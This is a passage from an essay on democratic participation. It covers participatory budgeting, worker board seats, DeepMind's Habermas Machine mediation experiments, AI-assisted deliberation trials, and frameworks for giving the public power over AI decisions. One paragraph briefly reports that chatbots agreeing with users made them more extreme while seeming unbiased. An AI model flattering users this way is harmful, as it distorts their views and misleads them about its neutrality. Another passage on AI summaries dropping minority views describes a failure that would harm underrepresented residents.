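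Participatory budgeting does well on options, because residents write the proposals, and on effect, because the city normally builds the winning projects. But it usually covers a small part of the budget. Paris promised to let residents allocate about 5% of the city's investment spending between 2014 and 2020. An online vote may also involve little discussion, and an AI agent could easily fill in the ballot for a resident. Officials can also end the program. Porto Alegre's mayor suspended that city's program in 2017, after nearly three decades.

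### Workers on company boards

Companies decide much of what an economy produces, and in several European countries employees elect some of the directors. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and approves major plans. Companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give them a third.

Workers can't pass anything by themselves under either rule. On a 12-seat board with four worker members, they need three shareholder members to join them. With six, they need only one, but the chair, whom the shareholders effectively choose, has a second vote if the board splits evenly. So employees hear the plans, can argue about them and sometimes win, but the owners can still decide the outcome if their members vote together.

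Germany provides good evidence against critics' long-standing prediction that worker directors would push up wages and scare off investors. A reform in August 1994 ended the rule giving workers a third of board seats for small stock companies founded after that date, but kept it for older ones. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared otherwise similar companies founded on either side of the date. Those with worker directors didn't pay noticeably higher wages, and if anything they invested more. The wage result also suggests that a third of the seats gives workers little power to change how a company shares its income.

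Worker board seats also represent only a company's own employees. The employees of a heater factory may know that a cleaner model is possible, but they share the owners' interest in selling the dirty one. The workers' share of seats depends on how many people the company employs. If AI lets a company cut its staff from 2,400 to 1,900, that share falls from half to a third, and a company that runs almost entirely on AI would have no worker directors.

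### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Assemblies are expensive, and only a few people can talk to one another at once. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could mediate. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

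The system works as follows:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.
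5. The people rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the people rank those and choose between the old winner and the new one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The system uses predicted votes only to narrow down the drafts, so the people make the final choice, which a political proxy would make for them.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, 75 groups each had an amateur human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the better statement. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, which is a modest margin, and the comparison left out the stage where people criticise a draft. The criticisms helped, since people preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases.

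People's opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on one side minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among people who only read one another's opinions. But groups also converged when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from good mediation more than from AI.

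A system built to win approval might favour the majority, so Tessler and colleagues measured how closely each statement matched the views on either side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still shifted more often towards the majority than away from it.

The researchers then held a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without hearing from experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the statements caused the shifts. They also warn that the system can't check facts, so a badly informed group may agree on something false.

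Some critics object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to be steered towards consensus. A statement that everyone can accept may also avoid the question that divides them. The town could unanimously agree that "heating should be clean and affordable" without deciding anything about heaters.

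In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to include many more people. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and then among those groups. Anyone could read the statements from each stage, which would be easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

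But a view that many residents share can be left out of every table's statement. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents worry that a heater ban will hurt tenants, and two of them sit at each table. If the statements omit points that only two people raised, none will mention this worry, although a fifth of the town shares it. To prevent this, each table would need to report minority views and how many people hold them.

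### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The Habermas Machine ran on a model that was already old in 2024. More recent research has looked at other ways AI could help people deliberate, particularly by preparing them for a discussion. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Enríquez in which a chatbot asked people to explain their political views but gave them no new information. Participants' positions became less extreme, apparently because they had thought about how others saw the issue, and they felt as much in control as people who hadn't used the chatbot.

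It is hard to know how much of that comes from the chatbot and how much from stopping to think. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) sets out a randomised experiment to separate the two. All participants read the same introduction to a real policy. Some then reflect on it with an AI system, some reflect without one, and the rest skip this step. Everyone then discusses the policy in anonymous groups. A town would want this comparison before paying for software, because three good questions on paper might work as well.

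In *Agora* (2026), 44 students practised finding consensus with a tool that organised interviews with real people. Students with the full version reported being better at seeing other points of view, and the consensus statements they wrote acknowledged more of those views. The trial was very small, and part of the result was self-reported. But using AI to teach people to mediate is more hopeful than having it mediate for them, because they can then manage without it.

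AI can also make discussion worse. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people who talked with chatbots that agreed with them became more extreme and more certain in their views, and thought those chatbots were unbiased. They conclude that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in careful trials, which is far from working reliably in public use.

California has gone further than most governments in trying it. Its programme, Engaged California, began with survivors of the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Over six months they discussed what their communities needed and helped to write an action plan. The plan gave high priority to infrastructure, communications and financial support, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*. Government Technology lists the next steps for the state, local governments and utilities,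 such as burying power lines and improving emergency warnings. It's hard to tell how many of these steps the authorities would have taken anyway, because burying power lines is an obvious response to a fire.

The state then asked its own employees how to make government more efficient. ACSS's *“Engaged California” Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 took part over ten weeks. But an opinion article in the Miami Herald says the state invited more than 247,000, so only about one in 175 participated. That is enough to collect good ideas, but we can learn little from it about what most employees want.

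The state planned to separate those two jobs in a third round, on AI and work. MeriTalk SLG reported that from May 2026 anyone could describe their experience and suggest what the government should do, and that a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would then discuss policies in live forums. This seems sensible, because an open call can bring up options that officials missed, while a representative group is better at weighing them. A 2026 bill, AB 2103, proposed to make the programme permanent, according to a California Legislature analysis.

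### How much power does the public get?

Companies have also held public consultations about AI. In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic's staff removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and used them to train a research model. The company decided what to do with the public's suggestions, and it later used one of the principles in training a model that it released.

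*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers the Democracy Levels, a scale for comparing such efforts by how much power an organisation has handed over. The table applies the scale to a provider deciding how its shopping agents should treat environmental harm by default.

| Level | Who decides on the default |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider's staff decide alone |
| 1 | Staff ask a public panel for advice when they choose to |
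| 2 | The panel writes the rule, and it applies unless the provider rejects it by a process or on grounds set beforehand |
| 3 | The panel's rule binds the provider, if it is lawful and feasible |
| 4 | A binding panel meets automatically, for example before each new agent is released |
| 5 | The public also controls when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from level 0 to level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company, but its advice on general policy is only level 1. The board was never meant to represent the public, so a process can reach a high level without being democratic. Binding a company to a badly informed panel could also do harm. The framework therefore includes a "system card", a list of questions such as whether the panel is representative,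 whether its members are well informed, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Ovadya and colleagues have used the levels to rate processes that companies had already designed. No company appears to have publicly committed to reaching a particular level. One current effort is a deliberative forum on AI agents convened at Stanford University with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and others. The Collective Intelligence Project, whose survey results feed into the forum, says the forum will bring thousands of people into discussions of how agents should act and what limits they should observe. The forum stays at level 1 unless the companies promise in advance to adopt the participants' answers.

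RAND's proposed agency audits would check whether AI is taking power away from people who already have it. When a new model came out, governments, companies or researchers could use an audit to estimate how the model would affect human decision-making. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND was still developing the audits, so there are no results to judge them by.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum requirements for human participation in important decisions. On the heating committee with five people and four AI members, the town could require at least three people to support a proposal for it to pass. The four AI members could no longer pass a proposal with only one person's support. This would make it easier for people to block proposals, but it wouldn't restore their power to pass them, because they would still need all five of their votes to pass anything the AI members opposed.

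Their other main recommendation is to test whether an organisation could still go back to human decision-making. A planning office could do this cheaply by having staff handle 20 applications a year without AI. If they took three times as long as they had the year before, or couldn't find the procedures, the office would know, while it could still hire and train people, that it was losing the ability to work without AI.

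### Can 100 people speak for everyone?

Nearly everyone affected by an assembly's decision is absent when it meets. Choosing members by lot partly addresses this problem, because a random sample can show what the public would think if it had time to study a question. If the public were evenly divided, a random group of 100 would give one particular side 64 or more votes only about 0.3% of the time, but 55 or more about 18% of the time. An assembly's vote is therefore fairly strong evidence of what the public would think only when the majority is large.

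A citizens' assembly represents the public only if the people who accept an invitation are like those who refuse. Suppose the public is evenly split on a heater ban, but 10% of its supporters accept and only 5% of its opponents do. Two-thirds of the assembly will favour the ban before discussion begins. Matching members to the population by age and region won't correct this. It helps to match them by attitude as well, as Britain's 2020 climate assembly did by how worried people were about climate change. Paying members and providing childcare also help.

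Even a perfectly representative assembly leaves the rest of the public uninformed. Its members spend five weekends learning about a subject and may reach a conclusion that surprises their neighbours. Ireland dealt with this by letting all voters make the final decision. For smaller matters, an assembly could publish its main reasons and the best argument of those who disagreed.

AI doesn't remove this limit. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, a system can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* therefore lets AI representatives deliberate for people, which would bring back the problems of political proxies.

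### When officials ignore or steer the result

France's convention shows how easily a government can ask for advice and then take only what it likes. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* finds that governments often hold one-off consultations with little connection to actual decisions, and frequently don't tell people what became of their ideas.

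People who feel they have a say trust their governments more. In an OECD survey cited by the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), 69% of them reported high trust, compared with 39% of everyone surveyed. This doesn't show that a consultation would raise trust, because people who already trust their government may be quicker to believe that officials listen. A consultation that officials ignore could well lower trust.

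Politicians sometimes have good reasons to refuse an assembly's recommendations. The assembly may not know that a proposal breaks a treaty, or that two of its proposals would together cost more than the whole budget. The government should be able to refuse, but only if it explains why in public. The small German-speaking region of eastern Belgium has worked this way since 2019. Its parliament has to respond to each recommendation and justify any refusal. A permanent council of 24 residents follows up on the responses and chooses the subjects of new assemblies, so politicians don't control the agenda alone.

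Organisers can still influence an assembly through the experts they invite and the order in which members hear them. Letting supporters and opponents of a proposal each choose some of the experts makes this harder.

AI adds another way for someone to steer the result of public deliberation. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might group these under "community impact" or leave them out. This can happen without anyone intending it. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries regularly underrepresented minority views.

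Weinberg thinks better software won't solve the problem by itself, because most public bodies lack the staff to check what they buy. They depend on private vendors and often give up their right to inspect the system. He wants independent tests of whether AI summaries keep rare views as well as summaries written by people do, and would bar AI systems that fail. A town could run a simple version of this test itself by adding 20 invented comments about a problem nobody else had raised and checking whether the summary mentions it. It could also show residents how the system had classified their comments and let them object.

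### The cost of waiting

The American rules for allocating donated kidneys show how slow public deliberation can be. The old system gave weight to the years of life a transplant was likely to add, which seemed fair until people asked whether it discriminated against older patients. Several rounds of debate among patients, doctors and other members of the public produced a widely praised formula that weighs ten factors. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that this took 20 years. Many patients died waiting for a kidney in that time, although adopting a bad formula quickly would also have caused deaths.

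Software can speed up sorting comments and drafting text. Enríquez and colleagues would also use AI to make information easier to get, but not to rush the thinking.

When waiting is dangerous, officials can act first and let an assembly review what they did. The town could adopt a soot limit that expires after two years unless residents renew it. A provider could stop its agents from taking every cancelled clinic appointment at midnight, then ask a panel of patients for a permanent rule. The expiry date is important because people tend to leave a rule in place once they are used to it.

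### Elections and markets already do much of this

Elected bodies have some advantages over assemblies. Voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions, but they can't punish the 99 members of an assembly after it ends. Members of parliament also have years to learn a subject, and they have to fit their decisions within the whole budget. Lazar and Cuéllar argue in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025) that democracy needs both participation and delegation, because governments have to use expertise and people reasonably differ in how much politics they want in their lives.

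For goods such as coffee and headphones, markets respond to people better than any assembly could. A shopper who dislikes a product can stop buying it today without convincing anyone, and a seller who notices can change it within weeks.

| Institution | Who sets the options | Hearing reasons | Effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | Parliament chose the subject, members wrote the advice | At length, from both sides | A referendum and a new law | Another referendum |
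| French climate convention | The president set the goal, members wrote the proposals | At length, but mostly on part of the package | Many proposals weakened | A new law |
| Participatory budgeting | Residents | Varies, often little | Binding on a small budget | Next year's vote, though buildings remain |
| Workers on boards | Mostly managers | In private meetings | Shareholders can usually win | A later board vote |
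| Elected parliament | Mostly parties | Campaigns and debates | Strong | A new law or the next election |
| Market | Sellers | Buyers need not give any | Fast, but the rich count for more | Easy for coffee, hard for a railway |

An honestly elected parliament and a competitive market do most of what is needed to keep people directing economic and social progress, and replacing either with citizens' assemblies would be a mistake. But politicians put off questions that split their own parties, as Irish governments did with abortion, and they have a personal interest in the rules for elections. Markets don't account for the harm that smoke and resistant bacteria do to others, or for the needs of people who can't pay.

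Many people also doubt that their representatives serve them well. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Their answers reflect their opinion of politicians at least as much as their opinion of AI. If people come to prefer AI because parliaments don't listen to them, giving AI more decisions would make it harder for them to be heard. An assembly with some real power might give them a reason to stay involved.

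### Which questions are worth people's time?

Public attention runs out quickly. Suppose a town has 2,000 adults, each willing to give 20 hours to an assembly once every ten years. That provides 200 people a year, enough for six assemblies of 30.

A town can estimate whether to give a question one of the six places. Suppose a wrong decision about heaters would cost residents $200,000, and an assembly would lower the chance of that mistake from 30% to 10%, saving $40,000 on average. Its members' time would cost $12,000, at $20 an hour, and staff and experts would cost another $8,000. If the assembly delayed a ban by six months, 25 more households would buy dirty heaters, at a net loss of $200 each, or $5,000 in total. The town would still gain $15,000 on average. If the question were which day to collect the rubbish, and a wrong answer cost $5,000 before someone changed it, the same improvement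 would save only $1,000, so an official or an AI system should decide it.

The figures are invented, and a town could never know the chance of a mistake so exactly. But if it could undo a bad heater rule within a month, the loss would be much smaller, and it could try the rule and see whether it worked.

Ovadya and colleagues similarly see the strongest case for a public process on AI when a decision affects outsiders who can't reasonably avoid the effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. Their examples include whether AI agents may take part in the economy, and how safe a model must be before its developer releases it. A shopping agent's default choice of coffee would meet none of these conditions, because the person who drinks the coffee can change the default.

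A question can be worth discussing for reasons other than money. People may want to decide together whether AI systems should have votes on a committee, even if the committee would make good decisions either way. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 people who work on AI and democracy for their report *AI and Democracy*, and found broad agreement that the public should take part in decisions about how governments use AI. The interviewees included no venture capitalists and few people close to the current American administration, so the finding largely leaves out those groups' views.

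Whoever chooses the six questions controls the agenda. The council could pick three, and residents could pick the other three by petition. But agents would make a petition as weak a sign of real concern as a large number of letters. It might be better to ask 50 residents chosen by lot to spend an evening reading the longest petitions and last year's complaints, and to let them add a question of their own.
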